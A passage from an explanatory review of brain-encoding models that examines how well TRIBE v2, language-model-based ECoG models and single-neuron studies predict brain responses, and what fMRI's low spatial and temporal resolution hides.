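Here y(t − 1) is the activity of all 1,000 parcels one scan earlier, and x(t) is the embedding of the film, shifted to allow for the haemodynamic delay. The constants b and the tables of weights A and B are estimated entirely from other people's data. After the first prediction, the model uses its own previous prediction as y(t − 1) until the researchers supply new measurements.

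With new measurements every 32 seconds, the added history raised the correlation by 0.045 in the control network, 0.042 in the default mode network and 0.023 in the visual network. The gains were generally larger in regions where people's responses to the same film differ more, which suggests that the history carries information about the individual. More complex neural networks with the same inputs generally did no better than the linear model.

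Successive scans are similar regardless of how a person perceives a film, which explains some of this success. Zhao and colleagues simulated the same neural activity with different haemodynamic responses and found that recent activity generally remained useful for longer when the response was slower. Their test participants had also watched the same films as the training participants, so the model was tested on new people but not on new films.

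This kind of model requires scanning the person, so it is closer to a digital shadow than to a stand-in that could replace a volunteer.

### Classic experiments run on the model

Many standard experiments require only an average person. d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated several of them on TRIBE v2 and compared the results with real scans from Individual Brain Charting, a collection that covers many such experiments.

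For the visual localizers, the researchers gave the model pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters. Each picture became a one-second still video, and a new one appeared every eight seconds. The predicted responses peaked five seconds after each picture, as they should. For each category, they subtracted the average prediction for the other categories from the prediction at that peak. The resulting maps showed the expected regions: the fusiform face area, the parahippocampal place area, the extrastriate body area and the visual word-form area. Across 360 parcels, the predicted maps correlated significantly with the measured ones.

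This is stronger evidence than a good score on another film, because silent photographs separate faces from the voices that usually accompany them. Still pictures are also unlike anything in the training data. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), which uses the model to generate artificial scans for training decoders, describes still pictures presented as video as significantly out-of-distribution because they lack natural motion.

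The language experiments required more adaptation. The researchers translated the written sentences from French into English, converted them to speech with a synthesiser and gave the model both the sound and the text. The predictions again agreed with the known results:

| Comparison | Where the model predicted a stronger response |
|---|---|
| Speech against other sounds | Auditory association cortex and, less strongly, the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
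| Sentences about emotional against physical pain | Temporoparietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences against word lists | Mainly the left hemisphere, including regions involved in meaning |
| Complex against simple sentences | Mainly the left hemisphere, including Broca's area |

One of the speech comparisons is a weaker test than the others. The film used in the original experiment was not available, so the researchers compared scenes with and without speech from the Algonauts films, which are in the model's training data. All the comparisons also have well-known answers, so they show that the model can reproduce textbook findings about which kinds of stimuli activate which brain regions, but not how often it would be wrong about a question that no scanning experiment has yet answered.

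### Where things are on the screen

*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) looked for textbook findings that the model might miss. Early visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, in which each hemisphere responds to the opposite half of what a person sees. Primary auditory cortex contains a map of tone frequency. A region called MT+ responds more strongly to moving things than to still ones.

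There was good reason to expect trouble with the visual map. Like its predecessor, TRIBE v2 averages the video embedding over the whole frame. The video network describes each of P patches of the picture with a list of 1,280 numbers, v, and the rest of the model receives only the mean:

x = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_P)/P

If a face moves from the left of the screen to the right, the average barely changes because it is taken over nearly the same numbers in a different order. The embedding still contains the information that there is a face, which is why the face localizer works, but it has lost most of the information about where the face is. Some of that information could survive, since a patch's numbers may depend partly on its position in the frame.

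Strawa wrote down his predictions before running the model. He gave it the stimuli that researchers use to map real brains: rotating wedges and expanding rings, patterns flickering on one side of the screen, moving and still dots, and tones sweeping up and down in frequency. He also ran the whole analysis on an artificial model with built-in maps, to check that the analysis could find a map where one existed.

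| Test | Artificial model with maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response in V1 to the opposite side of the visual field (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Match with the human map of angles around the centre of gaze (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.02 |
| Spread of preferred tone frequencies (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Stronger response in MT+ to moving than to still dots (effect size) | 3.95 | 4.31 |

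TRIBE v2's predictions contained no usable map of left and right or of angle in the visual field, and almost every point in the predicted auditory cortex responded most strongly to the same frequency. Varying the width of the wedges, removing the soundtrack and making the tones equally loud did not change these results.

For motion, by contrast, MT+ contained 22% of the vertices with the strongest preference (the top 1%), although it covers only 0.42% of the cortex. Without the silent sound track that accompanied the videos, the figure fell to 10.7%, still about 25 times the region's share of the cortex.

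Two visual results are harder to interpret. The model showed no map of distance from the centre of gaze with the standard rings, but a map appeared when Strawa changed their geometry. He thinks the model is responding to overall properties of the picture that change with the rings, though he can't exclude the possibility that it weakly represents position. The predicted activity also followed the rotation of the wedges but did not form a map.

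Spatial averaging is a convincing explanation for the missing visual map, but Strawa inferred it from the published design and did not test a version of the model without averaging. Spatial averaging can't explain the missing frequency map, because d'Ascoli and colleagues did not average the sound over frequencies. The frequency map could be missing because of the speech network, a lack of pure tones in the training data, or the way the model combines its inputs. Primary auditory cortex also has only about 45 vertices at the model's resolution, so a very fine map would be hard to detect.

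The audit is a single-author preprint, but it has clear controls, and its visual result is what one would expect from the model's design. The current model is unsuitable for experiments that depend on where something appears on the screen or on the pitch of a tone. Training the same design on more data probably wouldn't restore the visual map, because the averaging happens before the part of the model that learns from brain recordings.

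### Charts without questions

Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, tested TRIBE v2 on an experiment outside the usual set of tests. In the original study (Walden et al., 2018), 20 people answered questions about data shown as bubble charts or three-dimensional surfaces. The researchers converted the charts to silent three-second videos, 60 pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, and ran them through the model in its average-person mode. They compared the predictions in the 14 clusters of cortex where the original study had found a difference.

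In 11 of the 14 clusters, the model's prediction matched the original study on which type of chart produced the stronger response. If each cluster were an independent coin toss, 11 or more matches would happen about 3% of the time, but activity in different clusters is not really independent.

The agreement was concentrated in regions for perception. The direction was correct in seven of the eight visual clusters and four of the other six. The predicted differences reached 0.142 in visual cortex but were only about 0.01 to 0.02 in the frontal clusters, so close to zero that a correct direction there means little. The researchers could not compare the sizes of these differences with those in the original study, because the model produces one fixed prediction and the study reported statistics based on variation between people.

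Some of the weakness in frontal regions may arise because the model was not given the task. Walden and colleagues' participants had to read a question, compare values and choose an answer, while the model received only the chart. TRIBE v2 has no obvious input for a written question. It takes in language as speech, so adding the question would simulate a person hearing it rather than reading it.

The original study found a stronger response to colour bubble charts in the left superior parietal lobule, which helps to process space, but the model predicted the opposite. The missing task is a less obvious explanation for this error. Spatial averaging might contribute, since a bubble chart shows values partly by position, but nobody has tested this.

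### Sentences chosen to drive or suppress a response

The TRIBE v2 experiments compare the model's predictions with results researchers already had. In IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, the model's developers caution that predictions for new stimuli and new people still need experimental testing.

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) carried out such a test with a much simpler model. Five people each read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the response over the left-hemisphere language network, a group of frontal and temporal regions, and then over the five people. They used ridge regression to predict these averages from GPT-2 XL's embeddings. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.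 Because every sentence had six words and stood alone, this correlation could not come from word count or position in a text, which accounted for much of GPT-2 XL's success in Hadidi and colleagues' re-analysis.

The researchers then used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences. They picked 250 "drive" sentences that should produce the strongest responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," and 250 "suppress" sentences that should produce the weakest, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Their responses were 85.7% stronger to the drive sentences than to the original sentences, and 97.5% weaker to the suppress sentences. Four more people saw the sentences grouped by type. Their differences were smaller, at 12.9% stronger and 56.6% weaker, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the experiment presents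 the sentences.

This is a demanding test, because both the people and the selected sentences were new, and many of the predicted responses were far outside the range predicted for the training sentences. But the model did not work on every kind of sentence. In a smaller experiment with two people, the researchers altered sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. The real response rose by 57% when they tried to raise it, but did not fall when they tried to lower it. Many of the altered sentences looked like lists of words, which the training set did not contain.

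The model seems to have learned, among other things, how odd a sentence is. Among the original sentences, those to which GPT-2 XL assigned a lower probability produced stronger responses, with a correlation of −0.30 between response and log probability. Sentences that human raters found less grammatical or less plausible also produced stronger responses.

For single sentences, the model's predictions correlated at 0.43 with the average response of the three new people. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model would reach 0.62, so theirs reached 69% of the possible correlation. The share of explainable variance is the square of that ratio, or 48%, although a heading in the paper describes the result as "most explainable variance". For the original sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30 out of a possible 0.39, or 59% of the explainable variance.

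The estimate of 0.62 counts all differences between the three people as noise, including any that would recur if they read the sentences again. Tuckute and colleagues did this because they wanted to measure how well the model predicts a group. Their experiment shows that a model fitted to five people can predict, and even help to control, a response that other people share. It does not test whether the model could distinguish between those other people.

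## What do electrodes inside the skull add?

Electrodes show, to within a fraction of a second, when a patch of brain responds to a word. fMRI is too slow to do this for ordinary speech. Some electrodes can also record individual neurons. But electrodes cover less of the brain than fMRI does, since most patients have only one or two hundred recording sites.

### Grids, depth electrodes and single-neuron probes

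A surface grid is a flexible sheet of metal contacts that surgeons lay on the brain, and recording from it is called electrocorticography (ECoG). *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Speech Arrest During Direct Cortical Stimulation Mapping* (2025) describes a standard grid of 64 contacts, spaced 10 millimetres apart in an eight-by-eight square. Each contact picks up the combined activity of nearby neurons, so the grid misses much of what happens between contacts or deep in the folds of the cortex.

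Depth electrodes are thin probes that surgeons insert into the brain, so the probes can reach its folds and deeper structures. In *Brain Treebank*, Wang, Yaari and colleagues (2024) recorded from patients who had 12 to 18 probes each. Every probe had 6 to 16 contacts, each two millimetres long. These contacts also pool the activity of many neurons.

Separating individual cells requires much smaller contacts, such as those on Neuropixels probes. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (Leonard et al., 2024) used these probes to record 685 neurons at nine sites, an average of about 76 per site.

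| Method | What it picks up | Timing | Typical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface grid | Pooled activity near each contact | Milliseconds | 104 to 255 contacts per patient in one study |
| Depth electrodes | Pooled activity near each contact, including in deep structures | Milliseconds | 106 to 246 contacts per patient in one study |
| Neuropixels | Firing of single neurons | Milliseconds | About 76 neurons at one site |
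| fMRI | Blood oxygen | Seconds | Whole brain |

Surgeons place the electrodes where patients medically need them and usually remove them within days, so researchers cannot choose which brain areas to record or collect more data a month later. *Dynamic interactions between anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex* uses recordings of patients watching films. The study required contacts in both regions named in the title, and only five of 13 patients with depth electrodes met this and the other criteria.

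### A separate model for every delay

Most encoding models of speech predict an electrode's high-gamma power. To fit one, researchers mark the moment each word begins and measure the average power in a short window at a chosen delay from that moment. They then use linear regression to predict this power from the word's embedding:

predicted powerᵢ(τ) = w(τ)·xᵢ + b(τ)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of word i, and τ (tau) is the delay, which is negative for windows before the word begins. The researchers estimate separate weights w and constant b for each delay. They score each model by the correlation between predicted and measured power across held-out words. Moving the window in 25-millisecond steps across the two seconds on either side of a word requires 161 models per electrode.

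fMRI researchers usually put several delays into one regression instead. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, explain why this is impractical with electrodes. At 20 measurements a second, a model might need 20 or more delayed copies of an embedding that is already large.

The scores form a curve when plotted against the delay. Its height shows how well the embedding predicts the electrode's activity, and its peak marks the delay at which the prediction is best. Researchers can compare the peaks to work out the order in which different areas respond to the same word. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* uses this kind of timing to compare the brain with a language model, and reports that the sequence of responses matches the order of the model's layers. The curves are less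 precise than the 25-millisecond steps suggest, because neighbouring windows share much of their data (seven eighths if each window is 200 milliseconds long).

### Activity before a word begins

The best-known curve of this kind comes from Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. Nine patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while the researchers recorded from 1,339 electrodes, 1,106 of them in the left hemisphere. GloVe embeddings, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs, significantly predicted activity at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere. GPT-2's embeddings, which also depend on the preceding words, did so at 208.

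The GloVe curve peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain constantly predicts the next word and represents it in advance.

People can make such predictions. When 50 other volunteers worked through the transcript and guessed each next word, they were right 28% of the time on average. Words that were easy for them to guess also tended to be easy for GPT-2 to predict (r = 0.79). The recordings suggested that the patients, too, predicted words, without being asked to. When GPT-2 guessed wrongly, brain activity before the word matched the wrong guess, while activity afterwards matched the word the patients heard.

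With GPT-2's embeddings, the researchers could predict activity as early as four seconds before a word. At the podcast's pace, that is about eleven words ahead, much too far for a listener to know which word is coming. GPT-2's embedding of a word also contains information about the words before it, which is the most likely reason the early predictions worked.

### Could the words themselves explain it?

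In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that correlations between neighbouring words could produce all of the apparent anticipation, even with GloVe embeddings. For example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression can use the embedding of "Holmes" to predict the brain's ongoing response to "Sherlock", before the listener has heard "Holmes" and even if they don't expect it.

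A simplified example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose a single number describes each word, and the numbers of neighbouring words correlate at 0.3. Suppose also that the brain predicts nothing, and its response to a word correlates at 0.5 with that word's number. If nothing else links the current response to the next word's number, the two will correlate at 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.

To test the idea, Schönmann and colleagues ran the same analysis on signals that cannot anticipate anything. They replaced the brain recording first with the GloVe embedding of the word playing at each moment, and then with the loudness of the speech and its energy in eight frequency bands. In both cases, a word's embedding predicted the signal before the word began, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. Researchers had taken these two patterns as signs of prediction in the brain, but both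 also appeared in the words and sound of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues used.

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. In one check, they gave every word a random embedding and dropped all pairs of neighbouring words that occurred more than once. The brain activity before a word remained predictable. But when Schönmann and colleagues applied the same check to the podcast's audio, the sound before a word remained predictable too. Dropping repeated pairs doesn't remove looser regularities. A noun might follow "the" in one sentence and "a" in another, so no pair repeats, but the regression can still learn that a short, quiet word tends to come before the noun.

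A stricter check subtracts from each embedding everything that the previous word's embedding can predict. This removed the links between neighbouring embeddings, but the altered embeddings still predicted the earlier sound. Each altered embedding still identifies its word, so a regression can relearn which sounds tend to precede that word.

The evidence from GPT-2's wrong guesses has a similar weakness. GPT-2 computes its guess from the words the patient has just heard, so the guess may contain more information about those words than the surprising word that follows does. Brain activity that reflects only the earlier words could then match the guess better than it matches the surprising word.

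Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that the brain predicts language. Other evidence supports it, such as reading times, which vary with how predictable a word is. They suggest testing whether brain activity before a word is more predictable than the stimulus alone would make it. The public recordings they analysed did not pass this test, but they were made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head and is noisier than ECoG. Schönmann and colleagues think electrode data might pass. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) also concludes that results like the curve before a word do not show that the brain activates words in advance. For now, the curve is weak evidence of prediction.

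*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) adds to the doubts about whether language models predict brain activity because they are good at predicting the next word. The last layer is always best at predicting the next word, but a middle layer is best at predicting brain activity. If next-word prediction were the reason, the same layers should be best at both. Across all layers and models, the correlation between next-word error and brain score was −0.53 for fMRI and 0.21 for ECoG, whereas a close link would give a value near −1.

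### A hundred hours of conversation

A single podcast is a small sample of language. In *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) recorded four patients around the clock during hospital stays of several days to a week, as they talked with family, friends and staff. The recordings include about 50 hours of listening and 50 hours of speaking, with 520,209 words in all. The researchers analysed signals from 644 electrodes in the left hemisphere.

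They took three embeddings of every word from Whisper, a network that transcribes speech. The acoustic embedding comes from the network's input, the speech embedding from the last layer of the part that processes sound, and the language embedding from the part that produces the words. The table shows how many of the 644 electrodes each one predicted significantly:

| Embedding | While speaking | While listening |
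|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | 64 | 46 |
| Speech | 274 | 186 |
| Language | 154 | 135 |

Correlations on held-out conversations reached 0.50 at the best electrodes, mainly in areas for hearing and for moving the mouth and face. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, the language embeddings did better than the speech embeddings, with correlations up to about 0.25. These figures are not comparable with TRIBE's average of 0.21 because they come from selected electrodes and from responses to single words. Using only a quarter of the training data hardly changed the results, so a lack of recordings does not seem to limit this linear model.

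The peaks came when one would expect for listening and speaking. When patients listened, the speech embeddings predicted activity best in the superior temporal gyrus, an auditory area, 54 milliseconds after a word began. The language embeddings predicted it best in the inferior frontal gyrus, at 247 milliseconds. When patients spoke, the order was reversed, with a peak in the inferior frontal gyrus about 505 milliseconds before the word and one in the areas that control movement about 200 milliseconds before. These are averages, and individual electrodes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds in two of the areas. fMRI could not separate any of these peaks in time.

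Links between neighbouring words also complicate these results, but they don't easily explain why the curve peaks before a word when the patient is speaking and after it when the patient is listening. A natural explanation is that a speaker has to plan a word before saying it. Some areas had a second peak about 200 milliseconds after the patient began a word, which the researchers attribute to patients hearing their own voices. Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, recorded brain activity from both people in a conversation at once, in five pairs of patients, and used a language model's embeddings to relate the speaker's activity to the listener's.

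### Patients watching films

The Brain Treebank is something like an intracranial counterpart to CNeuroMod's fMRI dataset. Ten patients aged 4 to 19 watched films of their choice at Boston Children's Hospital. The 43 hours of recordings come from 1,688 electrodes and cover 26 viewings of 21 films, with 223,068 spoken words. Annotators checked the start time of every word by hand, because an error of a tenth of a second matters more here than in fMRI. About 16% of the electrodes responded significantly to words even after the researchers had accounted for the sound and the picture.

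Subramaniam and colleagues (*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*, 2024) looked for places where the brain combines vision and language, using recordings from seven patients watching films. They predicted activity at 1,090 sites in 161 time windows around each word or cut between scenes, and tested the predictions on contiguous parts of the film held out from training. They counted a site as a candidate for combining vision and language if a network trained on both pictures and text predicted its activity better than networks trained on only one of them.

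Such networks often also differ in size and training data, so the researchers compared versions of one vision network with the same design and training pictures, one of which had also learned from captions. This comparison identified an average of 141 sites, or 12.94%. They also tested some candidates against models that merely join separate picture and text embeddings. This second test addresses the problem with TRIBE, where simply adding the contributions of the senses could explain the benefit of combining them.

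Even the controlled comparison does not establish that a site receives language. The vision network trained with captions still receives only pictures when it predicts brain activity, but the captions may have taught it to represent what objects are as well as how they look. It could therefore outperform a network trained without captions at predicting activity in a purely visual site that responds to the kind of object on the screen.

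### Pooling patients with different electrodes

An fMRI model can have the same 1,000 outputs for everyone, but electrode positions differ between people. Anna may have an electrode in auditory cortex where Ben has none, so researchers cannot simply combine their recordings.

Some models take the intracranial recordings themselves as input. *BrainBERT* (2023) learns to represent the signals from unlabelled recordings, and *Population Transformer* (2024) learns to represent the activity of a whole set of electrodes. Researchers then train a small decoder on these representations, for example to detect whether someone is speaking in the film. These models can help extract more information from a patient's recordings, but they cannot stand in for the patient because they do not predict the response to a new film.

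Zahorodnii, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroprobe*, turned the Brain Treebank into a test for such decoders. Each of its 15 tasks asks for a yes-or-no answer from one second of brain activity, such as whether the current word is a verb or whether the sound is loud. There are three levels of difficulty:

- The decoder trains on one half of a film and is tested on the other half, with the same patient.
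- It trains on one film and is tested on another, again with the same patient.
- It trains on one patient and one film, and is tested on different patients and different films.

The last is the hardest, partly because the electrodes are in different places in each patient. The researchers train on the patient with the most electrodes across both hemispheres, to get as much overlap with the other patients as possible.

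Neuroprobe also includes a result that looks like prediction but may have another explanation. Using brain activity from 250 milliseconds before a word, decoders classified whether the word would begin a new sentence. They scored 0.55, slightly better than chance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zahorodnii and colleagues see a hint that the brain anticipates the sentence, but speakers often pause between sentences, and a decoder could do as well by detecting the brain's response to the pause.

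Encoding models can pool data from several people much as TRIBE does, with a shared network and separate output weights for each electrode. Vaidya and colleagues fine-tuned WavLM, a speech network, to predict the fMRI responses of three people who each listened to about 18 to 20 hours of stories. They then froze the network and used its embeddings to predict the electrode recordings of the nine podcast patients.

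The fMRI training significantly improved the predictions, most of all in auditory cortex, but the benefit was small. The power of the prediction errors fell by 1.16% for fluctuations slower than one every four seconds, and by 0.6% for faster ones. fMRI with an image every two seconds cannot record the faster fluctuations, but it can help predict them because the slow BOLD response depends partly on fast features of the sound. A network that learns to predict the slow signal therefore has to represent those features. The benefit grew with the logarithm of the number of stories, so each doubling of the fMRI data added about the same amount.

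Other researchers have tried similar transfers. *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* (2025) combines MEG with fMRI and tests the resulting model on ECoG without training it on those recordings. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) predicts electrode responses from Whisper's embeddings. It uses the same nine patients and half-hour podcast as Vaidya and colleagues, so two of the newest intracranial models depend on one short recording. It's hard to know how well their results would hold for other speech.

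### What single neurons show

Leonard and colleagues used Neuropixels probes to record from the superior temporal gyrus while people listened to sentences. At each site, one feature of speech dominated, such as a type of consonant or the pitch of the voice, but a substantial share of the neurons responded to other features. Neurons at similar depths in the cortex tended to respond to similar features.

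A pooled signal cannot show this mixture. Suppose 60 of 100 neurons respond only to a certain consonant and the other 40 only to a rise in pitch, each with a strength of 1. The average response is 0.6 to the consonant and 0.4 to the rise in pitch. A hundred identical neurons that respond to both, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, would give the same averages. An encoding model could predict the pooled signal perfectly in both cases without revealing which group of neurons produced it.

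In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali and colleagues (2024) also found neurons in prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to words from particular domains of meaning. They could decode a word's domain from the joint activity of these cells, even in stories unlike the material used to train the decoder. fMRI models can detect responses to meaning in the cortex too, but they cannot show that cells in the same small area prefer different meanings.

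Leonard and colleagues also found that activity across all layers of the cortex predicted the high-frequency signal at the surface. This supports using high-gamma power as a measure of local firing, since the surface signal reflects more than the uppermost neurons.

To compare the methods properly, researchers need recordings of brain responses to the same material. *Multimodal single-neuron, intracranial EEG, and fMRI brain responses during movie watching* (Keles, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) provides all three kinds of data for one film. A model could use the same film embeddings to predict single-neuron activity, intracranial EEG and fMRI responses, so differences in its scores would not come from a change of film.

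Differences between the fMRI and electrode recordings could still come from a change of circumstances. In *Open multimodal iEEG-fMRI dataset from naturalistic stimulation with a short audiovisual film*, 51 patients with electrodes and 30 people in a scanner watched excerpts from a *Pippi Longstocking* film, but only 18 did both. Those 18 were scanned first, typically several weeks before surgery. They had therefore already seen the film when researchers recorded from the electrodes, and recognition can change the brain's response.

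Single-neuron datasets are growing. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons* (Darcher, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 29 patients, with an average of 79 neurons each. By comparison, the shared core of the mouse model was trained on more than 8,000 neurons per animal.

### Is any of these models a digital twin?

No intracranial model passes all the tests for a twin. The conversation models do well on the test of new material, because no two conversations were the same. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* goes further by predicting responses to words left out of training entirely, using dense electrode arrays in three patients. But each study tested its models on the same patients and in the same kind of setting as in training, so neither shows how well a model would predict responses to unfamiliar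 kinds of input.

These models are individual in that researchers fit each electrode separately. It is hard to check how much this matters, because two patients rarely have electrodes in quite the same place. In the face-area study, by contrast, researchers could apply one person's model to another person's face area. Researchers also can't update a model after surgeons remove the electrodes.

Electrodes can stimulate the brain as well as record from it. Surgeons can pass a current through them to find places where stimulation stops a patient from speaking, and *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Speech Arrest During Direct Cortical Stimulation Mapping* predicts these places from recorded activity and connections between areas. An encoding model that receives only words has no input for a current, but recordings like these could be used to build and test a model that has one, which ordinary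 fMRI data do not allow.

The conversation models also include behaviour, but as an input. They take the words a patient said and predict the brain activity that came before them. To predict the behaviour itself, researchers need a decoder, which works from brain activity. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* reports that prefrontal neurons contain detailed information about the sounds and syllables of a word before the person says it. A decoder can use this information to detect a word the speaker is already planning. But because it needs the person's brain activity at that moment, it cannot predict what the same person would say or choose in a situation that has not yet happened.

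## What does the low resolution of brain recordings hide, and would more data recover it?

An fMRI voxel averages the activity of roughly a hundred thousand neurons over several seconds, so very different patterns of firing can produce the same measurement. More hours of scanning reduce the noise in that average and help a model predict it, but they don't show what the individual neurons were doing. Finer scanners recover some of the lost detail, and researchers at Stanford are working on the assumption that a model can infer much of the rest.

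### How many neurons share one measurement

The Natural Scenes Dataset uses voxels 1.8 millimetres across, each with a volume of about 5.8 cubic millimetres. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) used an electron microscope to map about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and found some 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. At that density, a 1.8-millimetre voxel holds about 330,000 cells and 870 million synapses.

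Most of these cells are either glia, which support and supply the neurons, or part of blood vessels. In an article by Sanders for the University of California, the Berkeley psychologist Silvia Bunge says a voxel from a standard hospital scanner contains about 600,000 neurons, and a 0.4-millimetre voxel from a new scanner contains about 850. If the standard voxel is three millimetres across, her figures imply between 13,000 and 22,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A 1.8-millimetre voxel full of grey matter would then contain roughly 80,000 to 130,000 neurons.

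Film models usually work with larger units. Human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and dividing them equally among the units gives a rough idea of the scale:

| Unit | Neurons behind one number |
|---|---|
| Parcel in the 2025 Algonauts competition (1,000 in all) | 16 million |
| Vertex in TRIBE v2 (20,484 in all) | 800,000 |
| Voxel in a standard hospital scanner | 600,000 |
| Voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset | 80,000 to 130,000 |
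| Voxel in the new Berkeley scanner | 850 |

The second version of TRIBE predicts activity at about 20 times as many points on the cortex as the first. Meta calls this activity "high-resolution" and the recordings behind the first version "low-resolution". But each point in the second version still represents several times as many neurons as a voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and all of the second version's training data came from ordinary 3-tesla scanners. In average-person mode, the model also blurs any fine pattern that differs between brains.

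Some gaps in a model's predictions come from its design rather than from the scanner. TRIBE v2, for example, has no usable map of left and right in the visual field, although fMRI can record that map easily.

### Four words in one image

The scanner used for the CNeuroMod films took an image every 1.49 seconds. In the podcast that the electrode researchers used, the speakers said about one word every 0.36 seconds. At that pace, about four words go by between images. TRIBE v2 produces a prediction every second, but only because d'Ascoli and colleagues resampled all the recordings to that rate, and resampling cannot add timing information that the scanner did not record.

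A faster scanner would help only a little, because the blood response is slower than the scanner. A simple curve that approximates the haemodynamic response is

h(t) = t⁵e^(−t)/120

where t is the number of seconds since a brief burst of neural activity. The curve peaks at exactly five seconds. If neural activity rises and falls f times a second, the BOLD signal follows at the same rate, but the size of its swings shrinks by a factor of

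1/(1 + 4π²f²)³

When a brain response rises and falls once every ten seconds, 37% of the swing survives. When it rises and falls once every two seconds, less than 0.1% survives, which is too little to detect above the noise of a normal recording. A response that rises and falls with every word is faster still.

Fast events do leave a trace in fMRI when they change the total amount of activity. A burst of rapid speech, for instance, may evoke more activity over several seconds than a pause does. Such traces probably explain why fMRI training helped Vaidya and colleagues' speech network. The main thing fMRI loses is the order of events within a second or two. The BOLD signal looks almost the same whether one area responds a fifth of a second before another or a fifth of a second after it.

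### What averaging destroys

Suppose half the neurons in a voxel prefer left-leaning edges and the other half prefer right-leaning ones. Each neuron fires 14 times a second for the edge it prefers and 6 times a second for the other. Whichever edge is on the screen, half the neurons fire at 14 and half at 6, so the average is always 10.

A second voxel could contain neurons that all fire 10 times a second whichever edge is shown. The firing of individual neurons would distinguish the two edges in the first voxel but not in the second. The voxels' average firing rates are identical, so a perfect encoding model of one would also be a perfect model of the other.

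An exact balance is unlikely in a real brain. If a share p of the neurons prefer left-leaning edges, the voxel's average response to the two edges differs by

8(2p − 1)

spikes per second. With p = 0.52, the difference is 0.32, compared with 8 in each neuron. The voxel now responds slightly more to left-leaning edges, but only 4% of the difference remains.

How much information about neurons' preferences survives in a voxel's signal depends on how the cortex arranges those neurons. If 100,000 neurons with random preferences are scattered through the voxel, the typical imbalance is 1/√100,000, or about 0.3%. But neurons with similar preferences often sit together in narrow columns. The Berkeley neuroscientist Jack Gallant tells Sanders that these are about half a millimetre across, so a 1.8-millimetre voxel covers about 13 of them. If each column has a random preference shared by all its neurons,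 the typical imbalance is 1/√13, or 28%, almost 90 times as large as when the same number of neurons are scattered.

fMRI is therefore much better at detecting properties that neighbouring neurons share. The face area is an extreme case, because it contains so many neurons with a similar preference that most of the preference survives averaging. A property that neighbouring neurons represent in a mixed arrangement could matter just as much to the brain and barely show up in a scan. The single-neuron studies in speech areas and prefrontal cortex found mixtures of this kind. An encoding model's map of the brain is thus partly a map of where similar neurons happen to sit together.

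### When blood oxygen and neural activity disagree

fMRI measures firing only indirectly, which adds to the problem of averaging. Its signal reflects the balance between the oxygen that blood delivers and the oxygen that cells use, and the usual interpretation depends on delivery rising faster than use.

Suppose blood brings 100 units of oxygen to a patch of cortex and the cells use 40 of them. When the neurons become more active, the cells use 44. Blood flow usually increases by much more, bringing, say, 130 units. The cells then extract 44/130, or 34%, of the oxygen instead of 40%. The blood that leaves is therefore richer in oxygen, which raises the BOLD signal.

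But suppose that in another patch, use also rises to 44 while delivery rises only to 105. The cells now extract 42% of the oxygen, so the blood that leaves is poorer in oxygen and the BOLD signal falls. The signal rises in one patch and falls in the other, even though the cells in both are working harder by the same amount.

*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp et al., 2025) reports voxels in which the BOLD signal and oxygen use seem to change in opposite directions. Oxygen use is itself only an indirect measure of firing, so the finding does not show exactly what the neurons in these voxels were doing. It does weaken the assumption that a higher BOLD signal always means more neural activity.

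No encoding score can reveal this problem, because researchers train and test the models on BOLD. Even if a model predicted such a voxel perfectly, a researcher who read the model's output as neural activity would get the direction wrong. The risk is smaller where electrodes have confirmed the fMRI result, and greater in experiments on models of areas where fMRI is the only evidence. More hours of the same scans would not reduce it.

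### Very different models can predict equally well

If many patterns of firing give the same voxel response, many models of the brain can fit the same scans. Researchers then cannot tell from the scans which model is right, however accurately each one fits. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

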